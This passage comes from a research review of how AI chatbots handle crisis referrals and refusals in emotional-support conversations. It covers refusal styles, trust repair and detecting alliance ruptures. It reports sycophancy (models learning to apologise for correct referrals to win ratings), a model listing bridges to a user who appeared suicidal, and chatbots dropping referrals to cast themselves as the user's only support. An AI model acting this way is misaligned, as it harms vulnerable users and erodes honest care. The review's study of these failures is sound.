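This change was a product update, not a safety intervention, and the posts came from only 381 accounts. Some complaints elsewhere do concern safety measures. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, found that about a sixth of the discussion was about model changes. One member said ChatGPT "feels way stricter now". *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), which examined Reddit posts about new models, includes a post from a user who had held certain conversations safely for months before a safety update began blocking them.

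*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) identified 30 occasions between 2023 and 2026 on which a company changed or ended an AI that people used for companionship. The researchers tracked the language of posts in Reddit communities devoted to these products. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes began. Several of these increases were larger when a change took away more of what people used to sustain the relationship. The researchers note that safety measures can have this effect too. When Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in late 2025, after the suicide of a 14-year-old user, some users found the loss very distressing.

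These increases partly reflect how the researchers chose the events. Apart from shutdowns and complete loss of access to a companion, they included a change only if users had visibly reacted badly to it. The study also measures what people post, and more posts expressing suicidal thoughts do not necessarily mean more suicide attempts.

Strong protest doesn't show that a change was wrong. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who sees users' attachment to a model as a safety concern, because a model very good at responding to emotions can lead its users to resist its removal. None of these studies isolates the effect of switching a single sensitive message to a stricter model, a practice OpenAI announced in 2025.

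### Is a bond with software an alliance?

In Bordin's account, an alliance requires agreement on goals and tasks as well as a bond. Some users do feel a bond. The man who saw ChatGPT as a friend was indignant that a friend would refuse to discuss something with him. But most of Varadarajan and colleagues' respondents were not strongly attached to an AI, though all had used AI for emotional support. About 31% scored at or above the middle of the scale for attachment to a particular AI, and 22% for reliance on AI.

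Ni and Yang compare an abrupt refusal to an alliance rupture, but they do not think people have a therapeutic alliance with a chatbot, because the relationship lacks shared goals, informed consent and professional accountability. An assistant may help a user talk through a divorce without the two ever agreeing on what the conversations are for. Usually, no one has told the user what will happen if they mention suicide. No licensing board can discipline the assistant if it handles that badly.

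A clinician in Tang and colleagues' study, explaining how therapists deal with consent, said she tells every patient at the start that she will have to act if she believes they are going to kill themselves. She added that the limits on what a therapist may do took a long time to establish, partly because some therapists had abused their patients. The New York survey of clinicians who had reported child abuse showed that human helpers don't always meet this standard either.

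An assistant could make up for part of what is missing by explaining its limits early and asking what kind of help the person wants, which Varadarajan and colleagues' respondents considered important. But only the company and the law can provide accountability.

In human therapy, a stronger alliance between therapist and client is associated with better outcomes. The surveys covered here did not use an alliance questionnaire, so they can't show whether the same is true of chatbots. The closest evidence is that people who more often experienced warmth from AI reported better results after their conversations (r = .36). Each person rated both the chatbot and their own results, which may have inflated the correlation.

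A closer bond may also have drawbacks. When chatbots acted like a human therapist, people tended to rely on AI more (r = .33) and to use it more in place of human support (r = .30). People with recent suicidal thoughts were more attached to AI than other respondents and reported more harmful experiences, but no greater benefits. The survey cannot show whether attachment caused any of this.

Despite these differences, the term "rupture" still makes sense, because on the user's side it requires only that the person counted on the assistant and felt let down. But a repair that makes the user feel closer to a chatbot won't necessarily leave them better off. When Varadarajan and colleagues asked people how important seven qualities were in an AI's reply, people put honesty about its uncertainty and limits first and emotional warmth last, though they valued both.

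### When chatbots fail to offer help

Making refusals rarer or softer could also cause harm. In a well-known test described by Ajmani and colleagues, GPT-4o received a message that mentioned a lost job, followed by a question about tall bridges in New York. It responded with a list of bridges. A person in danger would not have felt rejected by that answer, but it could have helped them harm themselves.

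In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues tested five models on 2,046 messages drawn from public collections of mental health text. Another model scored the replies using an expert-designed protocol. Several responded well when someone described a crisis openly, but all five struggled with indirect signs of risk and often gave formulaic replies that did not fit the person's situation. GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast gave harmful replies much more often than GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-V3.2, which rarely did. Companies have since released stronger models, and Transluce found that newer ones respond much better to users in obvious crisis.

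People at risk still report harmful replies. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 54% said that an AI had normalized harmful behavior, discouraged them from talking to other people or reinforced a false belief. The figure was 67% among those who had thought about killing themselves in the past year, and 19 of the 21 people who had recently stayed in a psychiatric hospital reported it. The survey relied on people's recollections and had no chat logs to check them against.

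Nepal and colleagues used 2,550 scripted conversations to test what current chatbots do when a user turns down a referral to outside help. The chatbot made a referral in every conversation, and in 99.7% of them it did so in its first reply. The scripted user then declined, for example with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", and kept declining for as long as the chatbot kept recommending outside help, up to ten times.

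The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after that first refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped at once, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals. In all five cases where the researchers tested two versions of the same chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner.

One reply from Claude Opus 5 seems well suited to a user who feels rejected. When the user declined a list of crisis lines, it replied, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also checked whether the user was safe, but did not mention the crisis lines again. The numbers were still on the screen. But the chatbots that dropped their referrals soonest also most often presented themselves as the user's source of support. Such replies may ease the feeling of rejection while making the person less likely to turn to anyone else.

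Persistence doesn't guarantee good care. After the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in fewer than 1% of its replies. The researchers say nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be. They also looked for an approach used in suicide prevention training: asking what stands in the way of getting help and trying to solve it. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help asked about such obstacles.

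About a fifth of the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional about their problems. This fear can be practical, as it was for one respondent who was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody to watch him if the respondent went into the hospital.

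## Which refusals, explanations and apologies by machines keep or restore trust?

In experiments, people dislike flat refusals most. They mind a refusal less when it comes with a reason, and least when the machine still gives some help. After a machine makes a mistake, an apology with an explanation often restores more trust than denial or silence, but a broken promise reduces trust further. Hardly any of these experiments involved people in distress, and none tested an apology for a safety intervention that was right.

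### Four ways of refusing

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people in the United States rate 3,840 chatbot replies, eight each. Participants imagined having a particular motive for each request. For a question about making fire without matches, the motive was either a camping trip or destroying evidence of a crime. The chatbot either answered fully or refused in one of four ways: flatly ("I can't answer that"), with a reason, by redirecting the person to a related topic, or by giving partial help, meaning general information without details that someone could act on.

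Participants rated each reply immediately on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how many points each kind of refusal scored above or below a full answer.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Willingness to use the chatbot again | Transparency | Feeling hurt or distressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | −2.98 | −2.63 | +1.58 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −2.19 | −1.10 | +1.20 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.25 | −1.77 | +1.10 |
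| Partial help | −1.41 | −1.21 | −0.94 | +0.26 |

Partial help reduced satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did, and it caused little distress. Giving a reason made a refusal seem much more transparent but only somewhat more satisfying.

For the partial help, however, Zheng and colleagues instructed a model to write replies that sounded cooperative but were deliberately vague and never mentioned leaving anything out. Participants still rated these replies at least as transparent as refusals that gave a reason. Each participant saw partial help only once, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when someone realizes the assistant is holding something back. One user interviewed by Tang and colleagues had realized this, and no longer knew which of the assistant's words to trust. Zheng and colleagues did not test the alternative of giving partial help and openly saying that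 something is being held back.

High ratings also don't show that a reply was right. Participants preferred full answers even when they imagined having a malicious motive. The type of reply explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate they found it, and the motive explained less than 1%. People seem to have judged the chatbot mostly by whether they got what they asked for. The survey did not measure trust, and the closest question was whether people would use the chatbot again.

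An earlier pair of experiments also found that brief refusals without a reason were the most frustrating. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared several styles of refusal and found that participants generally liked the one that redirected them to something else. But in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, redirection was no more satisfying than a refusal with a reason.

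### When does a reason help?

Giving a reason for a refusal may stop helping when refusals become frequent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed each of 599 people 18 questions with an AI system's replies. Each participant saw zero, two or four refusals. The refusals either stood alone or came with a short reason, such as that the system had found conflicting information.

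When participants got two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. When they got four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Participants who got four refusals with reasons saw each of the two reasons twice, so the reasons may have begun to sound scripted. A crisis referral that uses the same sentence every time might lose its effect for the same reason.

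Even when the system gave a reason for refusing, people rated their satisfaction near the bottom of the scale. They were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Refusing also did not lead people to consider the system's other answers more accurate. However, these refusals were about missing knowledge, so they are weak evidence of how people react when a machine refuses for safety reasons.

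Some reasons for refusing also put the blame on the user. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and had another model classify the replies. In about 70% of refusals, the models justified refusing by calling the request harmful, illegal or wrong. They cited their own rules in 6%, cited an inability to do the task in 1%, and gave no reason in 23%. Li and colleagues point out that citing an inability places responsibility on the machine, citing a rule places it on whoever made the rule, and raising a moral objection places it on the person who asked.

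Refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm were the warmest, but about 40% of them still presented the request as wrong. Li and colleagues worry that this could deepen the shame of people who already blame themselves. Their study included no users, so it did not test this effect. But Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rated refusals on ethical grounds much lower than ordinary answers.

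### A robot with a good reason

*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tracked trust over time in a situation closer to a warranted safety intervention. Its 38 participants played a 20-minute computer game in which they searched a burning building with a robot. Some fires needed both of them. Halfway through, the robot did not come when the player called, because it was helping someone else get out, which the player could not see. Half of the players received only the message "I'm busy," while the others learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. The robot came back after 30 seconds in both groups.

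The game repeatedly asked players how much they trusted the robot, from 1 to 10.

| Message | Before the refusal | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| A reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Giving a reason did little to reduce the immediate effect of the rejection, but it helped trust recover. If you picked one player at random from each group, the one given a reason would be more trusting at the end about seven times in ten. Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react emotionally to the rejection and only later think about why it happened. If so, experiments that ask for ratings immediately, as those by Zheng and colleagues and Nahar and colleagues did, may underestimate how much a reason helps.

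The result is tentative because each group had only 19 people. Players' scores on a longer trust questionnaire fell by about six points from before the game to after it in both groups. The robot had an unusually good excuse, and it soon came back to help. An assistant that gives someone a crisis line's number does so for that person's own sake, and the person may not agree that they need the line.

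### Repairing trust after a mistake

*A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) defines trust repair as an act by which an autonomous system tries to raise a person's trust after doing something that lowered it. Most of the older experiments used robots that made mistakes, and then compared four kinds of message:

- An apology expresses regret. According to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), researchers think it works by encouraging forgiveness.
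- An explanation tells the person why the mistake happened.
- A denial puts the blame elsewhere.
- A promise commits the robot to doing better.

A 2022 review by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert found no stable pattern in which trust repair strategies worked, and there seems to be no newer meta-analysis. Recent summaries still describe some recurring results. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) lists an apology combined with an explanation among the most effective repairs. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that apologies in which a robot accepts the blame can work better than denials, and that a denial is sometimes worse than no repair. Apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective as failures accumulate.

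*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* reports that trust fell further when a robot responded to its first failure with a promise and then failed again than when it had not responded to the first failure. This matters for replies such as "I'm not going anywhere", which Claude Opus 5 gave to a scripted user who had turned down a crisis referral. A message limit or a change of model could break that promise the same evening. Varadarajan and colleagues advise developers to avoid promises of permanent presence or guaranteed confidentiality, and to state the real limits on a system's memory, privacy and availability.

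Chatbot experiments also support apologies and explanations. Konopka and Wiesche (2025), in *Can "AI" Repair Trust?*, had a chatbot misunderstand people or fail to understand them. Apologies and explanations each led to more trust than no repair, with no significant difference between human-like and machine-like repairs. Asking the user questions did not help, perhaps because this left the user to sort out the chatbot's mistake, which is different from asking someone why a reply hurt.

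The apology people prefer depends on the mistake. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot let down a fictional user, Alice. Participants chose between a bare "I'm sorry", an apology that explained the cause, and one that acknowledged the effect on her. They generally preferred the explanation. But when the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who wanted to be an engineer, they preferred the apology that acknowledged the effect.

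A referral that feels like rejection is probably more like the career advice than like a wrong booking time, because it seems to reveal what the chatbot thinks of the person. If so, an explanation alone may not be enough. But every apology in the experiment came with a corrected answer, and Alice was always satisfied. An assistant that had good reason to give out a crisis line's number has no corrected answer to offer.

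### Incompetence or ill will?

Research on trust between people distinguishes breaches of competence, where someone tries to do right by you and fails, from breaches of integrity or goodwill, where they deceive you or turn out not to be on your side. The classic finding is that an apology repairs trust better after a breach of competence. The usual explanation is that an apology confirms that the person did it. Admitting a mistake does little damage because capable people sometimes make them, whereas a single admitted betrayal is strong evidence about someone's character.

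Robot experiments fit this only roughly. Webb and colleagues describe one in which an apology helped when people blamed a robot's error on a lack of competence. In another, a robot departed from a person's directions and gave various explanations. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed outside circumstances and least when it admitted a failure of integrity. In a third, no strategy fully restored people's trust in the robot's integrity after repeated failures.

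An assistant that makes a warranted crisis referral has judged the danger correctly and done what its designers intended, so it has committed neither kind of breach. But a user who replies "so you're done with me too" is accusing it of ill will, and to that user the referral resembles a breach of goodwill. Apologies work worst for that kind of breach. If the assistant apologizes for sending the number, it may seem to confirm that it was trying to get rid of the user.

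A better answer is for the assistant to say that the accusation is mistaken. Denial worked poorly in the robot experiments, but those robots had visibly failed. An assistant can admit that it gave the number and truthfully deny that it was ending the conversation. None of these studies tested this kind of denial. It could also sound defensive, especially if the assistant hasn't first acknowledged how the person feels.

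The assistant can also blame outside circumstances, for example by telling the user that safety rules require it to refer them to a crisis line. This may be true, since California law requires such referrals from companion chatbots. The robot that blamed outside circumstances regained the most trust. But Ashktorab and colleagues cite a study in which this worked better for machine-like agents, while human-like agents did better by taking responsibility. Blaming the rules also suggests that the assistant would not have made the referral if it had a choice, which gives the user a reason to ignore it.

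Some interventions involve a real breach. A mistaken refusal is a failure of competence, so a plain apology suits it. A plain apology also suits a clumsily worded referral, as long as the apology is for the wording. If an assistant has promised to keep a conversation secret and the company then alerts someone, that is a breach of integrity. Assistants sometimes make such promises, according to people in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey. Users who reported more of these promises also tended to rely on AI more (r = .28), so the people with the most to lose from a broken promise may be the most likely to have been promised secrecy.

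### Can an apology be honest when nothing went wrong?

The philosopher Nick Smith lists twelve features of a full apology, which Ashktorab and colleagues use to sort chatbot apologies. A person making a full apology acknowledges the facts, accepts responsibility for a wrong, no longer endorses what they did, and commits to not doing it again. They also mean it and feel sorrow or guilt.

"I'm sorry I gave you that number" fails this test if the referral to a crisis line was warranted, because there was no wrong to accept responsibility for. The assistant would make the same referral again, so it can't honestly disown the decision or commit to change. A person who believed the apology could also reasonably conclude that they didn't need the crisis line and that the assistant wouldn't bring it up again.

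In everyday English, "sorry" can express regret without admitting fault, as when people say it at a funeral. An assistant that says "I'm sorry that felt like being sent away" expresses regret for the effect on the person without taking back its decision. This can sound evasive, like a company apologizing for any inconvenience. It sounds less evasive if the assistant also says what it did, as in "You told me something very hard, and the first thing I did was give you a phone number." If the assistant should have acknowledged the person's pain first, it can also apologize for not doing so.

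An assistant may claim too much even by expressing regret, since nobody knows whether it feels any. Ashktorab and colleagues leave open whether a chatbot can apologize, and treat its words as an apology if they would count as one coming from a sincere person. An assistant can avoid the problem by describing the effect of what it said without claiming a feeling: "That came across as sending you away, right after you'd trusted me with this." This would be the safer wording for chatbots used by children in California, which may soon be barred from claiming to be capable of emotion.

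If developers tune an assistant for high user ratings, it could learn to apologize for referrals that were right. Ashktorab and colleagues cite research in which people rated an agent more highly when it took full blame and showed empathy. Such apologies would be a form of sycophancy, which respondents in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey rejected more firmly than any other AI behavior they had encountered. Respondents who had encountered more sycophancy also reported worse results from their conversations (r = .39), although the survey can't show that sycophancy was the cause.

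Developers seem to have moved away from apologies for now. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, compared with 0% to 4% by early 2026. Many of the old apologies were probably automatic and meant little. But Li and colleagues did not find that newer models consistently replaced them with other signs of warmth.

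### How far these results carry over

None of these experiments recruited people because they were in distress, and most of the requests had nothing to do with mental health. Zheng and colleagues' participants pretended to want answers about household chemicals, memes and identity documents, and Ashktorab and colleagues' participants watched someone else's conversation. A person who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts has far more at stake in the reply.

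Participants also had no history with the machine beyond a training session or a few questions. A user who has confided in an assistant for weeks has more reason to feel betrayed but also more evidence that it has been helpful, and these experiments can't show which matters more. An average from the general public may also be a poor guide to what people with recent suicidal thoughts want, since Varadarajan and colleagues found that this group was less keen on referrals.

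People's dislike of bare refusals is the finding most likely to carry over to emotional support conversations. Several experiments with different designs found it, and people who have used chatbots for support make the same complaint. The advantage of partial help is much less certain to carry over. An answer about chemicals can still be useful without the dangerous details, but when someone has asked only to be heard, there may be no details to leave out, and the assistant can help only by continuing the conversation.

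A reply that works well once could also work less well when repeated. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 81% of respondents had received generic or repetitive replies from an AI, and those who had received more of them reported worse results (r = .37). One respondent wrote that ChatGPT often forgets what they tell it "and then they feel worse too".

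## Can current models notice a rupture and answer it well?

Leading models can identify the type of rupture in a short script almost without error when asked to and given the definitions, but mental health experts rate the models' replies as only moderately effective. Finding ruptures in real therapy sessions has proved much harder, and none of the studies described here tested whether a model notices a rupture in a live conversation without being told to look for one.

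### Naming a rupture in a script

Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* They wrote 21 dialogues between a user and a chatbot, each about five turns long, adapted from the manual for the 3RS, the coding scheme that therapy researchers use. Fourteen dialogues contained one sign of rupture and seven contained two. These signs included the user giving minimal answers or going along with the chatbot to avoid conflict.

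ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Thinking and 22 mental health experts classified the scripts. The experts included psychologists, social workers, counselors and doctoral students, all with at least two years of clinical or supervised experience. Each expert classified seven scripts, giving 154 answers. Experts and models first chose from six broad categories, such as "avoidance" and "dissatisfaction", and then from the 14 specific signs within them.

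| Who answered | Matched the category | Matched the specific sign |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking | 21 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Experts | 113 of 154 (73.4%) | 86 of 154 (55.8%) |

### Why the perfect score means less than it seems

The researchers wrote each script to show a particular sign from the manual, and their prompt gave the models the manual's definitions of all 14 signs. The models therefore had to match each text to a definition, a task that suits them, so the results don't show that they notice ruptures better than clinicians do. *Artificial Authority* (2026), a review of language models as judges in healthcare, describes a similar advantage in an earlier study, where detailed scoring guidelines raised the average correlation between models' and humans' ratings of the alliance by about 24%.

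Knowing the 3RS manual seems to have helped the experts too. Those at least moderately familiar with it chose the right category in 80.2% of their answers, compared with 63.5% for the others. Years of clinical experience made no detectable difference. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may partly measure familiarity with the manual's categories.

In some scripts, the answer key itself is open to question because most or all of the expert clinicians who saw them disagreed with it. According to the key, one script showed a user defending themselves against criticism, which counts as confrontation. All seven experts thought the user was withdrawing by giving minimal responses. In another, the key said that the user was telling stories to avoid the work, but six of the seven experts thought the user was rejecting the chatbot's suggestion. The models' answers matched the key's category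 both times.

The models' reasons also differed in kind from the experts'. One of ChatGPT's explanations was that the user had firmly dismissed breaking assignments into smaller steps. That is a good reason, but it rests on a single explicit statement. Experts also considered how the conversation had developed and what was missing from it. In one script, a user describes a fight with her sister as funny and hilarious, with smiley emojis. One expert thought she was avoiding her real feelings. Another thought she might be sarcastic and said "we have no idea without context". A third expert wanted to know whether a user who gave short answers always wrote that way.

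Some of this uncertainty comes from the format. In *Pattern formation, ruptures, and repairs in treatments of personality disorders*, two raters trained for about 50 hours and then coded video and audio recordings with the 3RS. Their agreement was .84 for withdrawal and .69 for confrontation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. So people can apply the scheme consistently, but these raters had far more training and could see and hear the patient.

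A bigger problem for using such a model is that every script contained a rupture. The prompt told the models to pick at least one category, so they could not answer "none". Human coders can record that there was no rupture. In *Interpersonal Problems and Their Impact on Alliance Ruptures in Psychotherapy*, they rated each five-minute segment from 1 (no rupture) to 5, with 3 for a clear "textbook" case.

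This matters most for withdrawal, because many people who write "ok thanks, I'll call them" after a crisis referral mean it. The study shows that models can label false agreement when something is already known to be wrong, but not that they can distinguish it from real agreement. An assistant that treated every thank-you as a possible rupture would keep asking satisfied users whether it had upset them.

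The number of scripts was also small, so a model that is right 90% of the time would still get all 21 categories right about one time in nine.

### Finding ruptures in real sessions

Researchers have been trying for several years to detect ruptures in recordings of real therapy. Tsakalidis, Atzil-Slonim and colleagues (2021) made what they describe as the first attempt from transcripts in *Automatic Identification of Ruptures in Transcribed Psychotherapy Sessions*. They used 849 Hebrew-language sessions with 68 clients at a training clinic. After each session, client and therapist separately reported any tension or misunderstanding. They then trained a simple program to predict these reports from the words each person had used.

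The program predicted ruptures that clients reported only slightly better than a rule that always answered "no rupture". It scored 61.9 out of 100, against 59.0 for the rule, on a measure that balances missed ruptures against false alarms. Its lead was larger for ruptures that therapists reported, at 46.7 against 37.5.

The team found the results more encouraging for 72 sessions in which the client reported a rupture but the therapist did not. A version trained on therapists' reports flagged 29 of them (40%), mostly withdrawal ruptures. In one, a client talking about a husband who never helps her loses track and asks what the therapist's question was. The excerpt ends with her saying "I don't know," and she makes no complaint about the therapy that the therapist could have noticed.

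That 40% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the program raised false alarms. In the 341 sessions where neither person reported a rupture, at least one of the program's two versions wrongly flagged one in 136, which is also 40%. The researchers don't give a separate false-alarm figure for the version that caught the 29, so it may have done little better than flagging sessions at random.

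Language models have improved greatly since then. *CARE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of the alliance with clients' own ratings after each of 793 text-based counseling sessions from a Chinese online platform. Text sessions are closer to chatbot conversations than recorded speech is. The clients' ratings are also a better standard than a manual's labels, since a rupture matters because of its effect on the client.

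| Who judged the alliance | Goals (r) | Tasks (r) | Bond (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The counselor in the session | .30 | .30 | .22 |
| GPT-4o | .43 | .48 | .37 |
| CARE, a small model trained for this purpose | .52 | .50 | .46 |

Even GPT-4o, now an old model, came closer to the clients' ratings than the counselors did. The comparison is a little unfair to the counselors, because they filled in their own version of the questionnaire and were not trying to guess the clients' answers. But the result fits the older finding that therapists and clients often disagree about whether a rupture took place. The best correlation in the table, .52, leaves about 73% of the variation in clients' ratings unexplained.

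In two of CARE's mistakes, clients withdrew through their behavior while their words stayed pleasant. One arrived late and left early but wrote politely, and the model inferred a high level of respect. Another said at first that earlier sessions had helped, then gave minimal answers and stopped taking part, but the model put too much weight on the early praise. An assistant that relied on wording alone would make the same mistake with a user who thanks it for a crisis line's number and never comes back.

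CARE estimates the alliance over a whole session, so it cannot identify when a rupture happened. The same limitation applies to *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to score rapport in 1,573 therapy sessions. A low score might be useful to a supervisor the next day, but an assistant needs to identify which message went wrong while the user is still there.

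Speech offers clues that text lacks. In *Withdrawal ruptures in adolescents with borderline personality disorder psychotherapy*, Künsch, Fürer and colleagues (2023) trained a program to detect minimal responses from silences alone. They used 242 sessions with 22 adolescents, in which trained observers had found 516 ruptures. Given one stretch of a session with minimal responses and one without, the program could tell which was which about 89% of the time. This is a strong result, but minimal responses are the easiest target because going silent is part of their definition.

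The most useful clue to a rupture was a pause in which the patient didn't answer the therapist and the therapist spoke again. A text assistant usually waits for the user's next message, so this pattern doesn't appear. The assistant could measure how long the user takes to reply, but a twenty-minute gap may mean that the user is hurt or just busy.

Assistants with a camera could also use facial expressions. *VITA* (2023) describes a robot well-being coach whose designers built a rupture detector from facial and speech features in 100 videos. Researchers in this field use "rupture" more loosely, and in *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (2024), a competition to build such detectors, it meant any moment when the robot made a mistake or the user seemed awkward. Nine teams registered for *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025), which focused on robot errors in conversation, and two submitted models that beat the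 organizers' baseline. Many people would also object to an assistant watching their face while they talked about suicide.

### How the models chose to reply

In the second half of their study, Lee and colleagues asked each model to choose one of the 3RS's ten repair strategies for every script and write the chatbot's next reply. The experts described in their own words what they would do, and the researchers sorted these answers into the same ten strategies.

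| Model | Strategies used, out of ten | Most frequent choices in the 21 scripts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking | 5 | Validating the user's defensiveness (10), inviting thoughts and feelings (7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | Acknowledging its own part (6), validating the user's defensiveness (5) |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 5 | Changing the task or goal (11) |

As a group, the experts used all ten. They often validated the user too, but usually as a first step. One described validating the person, then explaining something relevant, then asking a follow-up question. Another would name the problem directly by saying, "I'm noticing something happening between us right now". Several said they would work out a new plan with the person.

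Gemini's habit of changing the task is reasonable when a user dislikes an exercise. It is more worrying in an assistant that has to make crisis referrals, because the easiest change is to drop the referral. Lee and colleagues did not test whether Gemini would do this.

The models differed from the experts partly because they had less freedom. Each model had to pick exactly one strategy per script and reply in one sentence, while the experts could combine as many strategies as they liked. Also, 22 people will produce more variety than one model. But the prompt does not explain why the models favored such different strategies from one another. Claude often began by admitting its own part in the problem, while Gemini often began by offering something else to do.

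### What the experts thought of the replies

The experts rated each reply from 1 ("not at all effective") to 5 ("most effective"). The average across 462 ratings was 2.99, almost exactly the midpoint. Claude averaged 3.14, Gemini 2.95 and ChatGPT 2.88. Claude's lead over ChatGPT was statistically significant in a direct comparison, but the overall difference among the three models was not quite significant. Which model did best depended on the script.

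Nobody rated replies written by the experts, so the study cannot show how far the models fall short of a human. A single sentence from a therapist might also have scored about 3. The experts' comments suggest they knew the replies came from AI, and eight of the 22 had a negative view of AI in mental health counseling, which may have lowered the scores.

The experts' most common complaint was that the models moved to solutions too soon. In one script, the user wanted to give more background. One expert said the model's reply kept pushing a plan to do something twice a week when it should have opened up the conversation. The user would have had good reason to feel unheard again.

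Experts also objected when replies assumed feelings the user had not expressed. Sympathizing with someone's pain can go badly wrong if the person is angry or bored. Therapists can make this mistake too, but they are more likely to notice it from the person's face. Other experts found the replies shallow, which is partly due to the one-sentence limit, or compared them to a textbook or a flow chart. One was embarrassed by lines that sounded like a robot imitating a therapist.

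The timing of a repair can also make it seem insincere. One expert pointed out that when a chatbot becomes caring only after the user complains that it isn't genuine, it seems to be trying "to frantically repair" things. An assistant that acknowledges the user's pain only after the user says "so you're done with me too" would have the same problem, however good its next message was.

Still, several experts were pleasantly surprised. They thought many of the replies acknowledged the problem and made a reasonable start. "For the first step after a rupture, I think it was okay," one said. Several saw nothing that would make the rupture worse, which matters because a clumsy attempt at repair can do harm. A few also praised replies that set limits without closing the conversation. One expert liked how a chatbot said, in effect, "I can't do this, but this is what I can do". Of everything the experts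 commented on, these replies are the closest to a well-delivered safety intervention.

The experts disagreed about how far a chatbot should go along with the user. One thought agreement was necessary after a rupture, while others said it would leave the person's thinking unchallenged or help them avoid the problem. An expert who wanted a balance suggested accepting that the user doesn't want to continue today, but making sure they can come back to the subject later.

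### Longer conversations and crisis referrals

A repair usually takes several turns, but Lee and colleagues tested only one. Nobody answered the chatbot's reply, so a good opening and a lucky guess could earn the same rating. *Beyond Compliance* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models over whole conversations. The client was another model, trained to resist as real clients do, for example by avoiding a subject or trying to take control.

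This simulated client resisted in about 41% of its replies to GPT-5.1 and 44% of its replies to Gemini 3 Flash. Across all eight models, the figure ranged from 38% to 52%. The researchers designed the client to be difficult, so the percentages are weak evidence of how real people would react, but some models did provoke more resistance than others.

Counselors then rated how well each model handled the resistance, on a scale from 0 to 3. SoulChat2.0, a model made for counseling, scored highest, at 2.14. GPT-5.1 scored 2.04 and Gemini 3 Flash 1.82. As in Lee and colleagues' study, the models were passable, and the counselors saw only limited progress after the client had resisted. *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (2026) warns that its simulated clients show strain more clearly than real ones, so success at detecting their ruptures should not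 be taken as a guide to real counseling.

Neither Lee and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues set out to test what happens after a safety intervention. Lee and colleagues list ruptures from ordinary therapy, such as complaints about an exercise, the schedule or a lack of progress. They mention no script in which the chatbot refuses a request or gives a crisis line number, which leaves out the hardest case, where the chatbot can't drop what upset the user. Experts in the study also stressed that people at risk of suicide should not use chatbots without a clear route to a human.

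Scripted conversations also leave out users who quit without replying, because a script always contains the user's next line. If a real user who leaves this way returns the next day, the assistant might get another chance, but only if it remembers what happened and recognizes that the silence may have been a sign of a rupture.

Models released since Lee and colleagues ran their tests may reply better. Nepal and colleagues tested some of these newer models, but they measured how long a chatbot kept recommending outside help after the user declined. A chatbot can stop recommending it without repairing the rupture.

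Lee and colleagues suggest passing the conversation to a human clinician when signs of strain persist despite attempts at repair. This makes sense for someone frustrated with an exercise. A user who already feels sent away might see the handover as another rejection, so the assistant would need to repair at least some of the rupture before offering it.

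## Which repair moves leave the safety intervention in place?

Five of the ten repair strategies in the 3RS can address a person's hurt while a refusal or crisis referral stays in place. Four others need more care when a machine uses them, and one, changing the task or goal, can undo the intervention. Nobody seems to have tested any of the ten after a real safety intervention, so this grouping is based on what each strategy does and on evidence from similar situations.

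### Sorting the ten strategies

In the opening exchange, the user said it would sometimes be easier not to be alive. The assistant gave them the 988 number, and they answered "so you're done with me too". The assistant could use any of the ten strategies in its reply.

| Strategy | What the assistant might say | Effect on the referral |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify a misunderstanding | "I gave you a number, but I'm not ending this conversation." | Leaves it in place |
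| Validate the person's defensiveness | "I can see why a phone number felt like being sent away." | Leaves it in place |
| Invite thoughts and feelings | "What was it like to get that number from me?" | Leaves it in place, but can wait if the danger is immediate |
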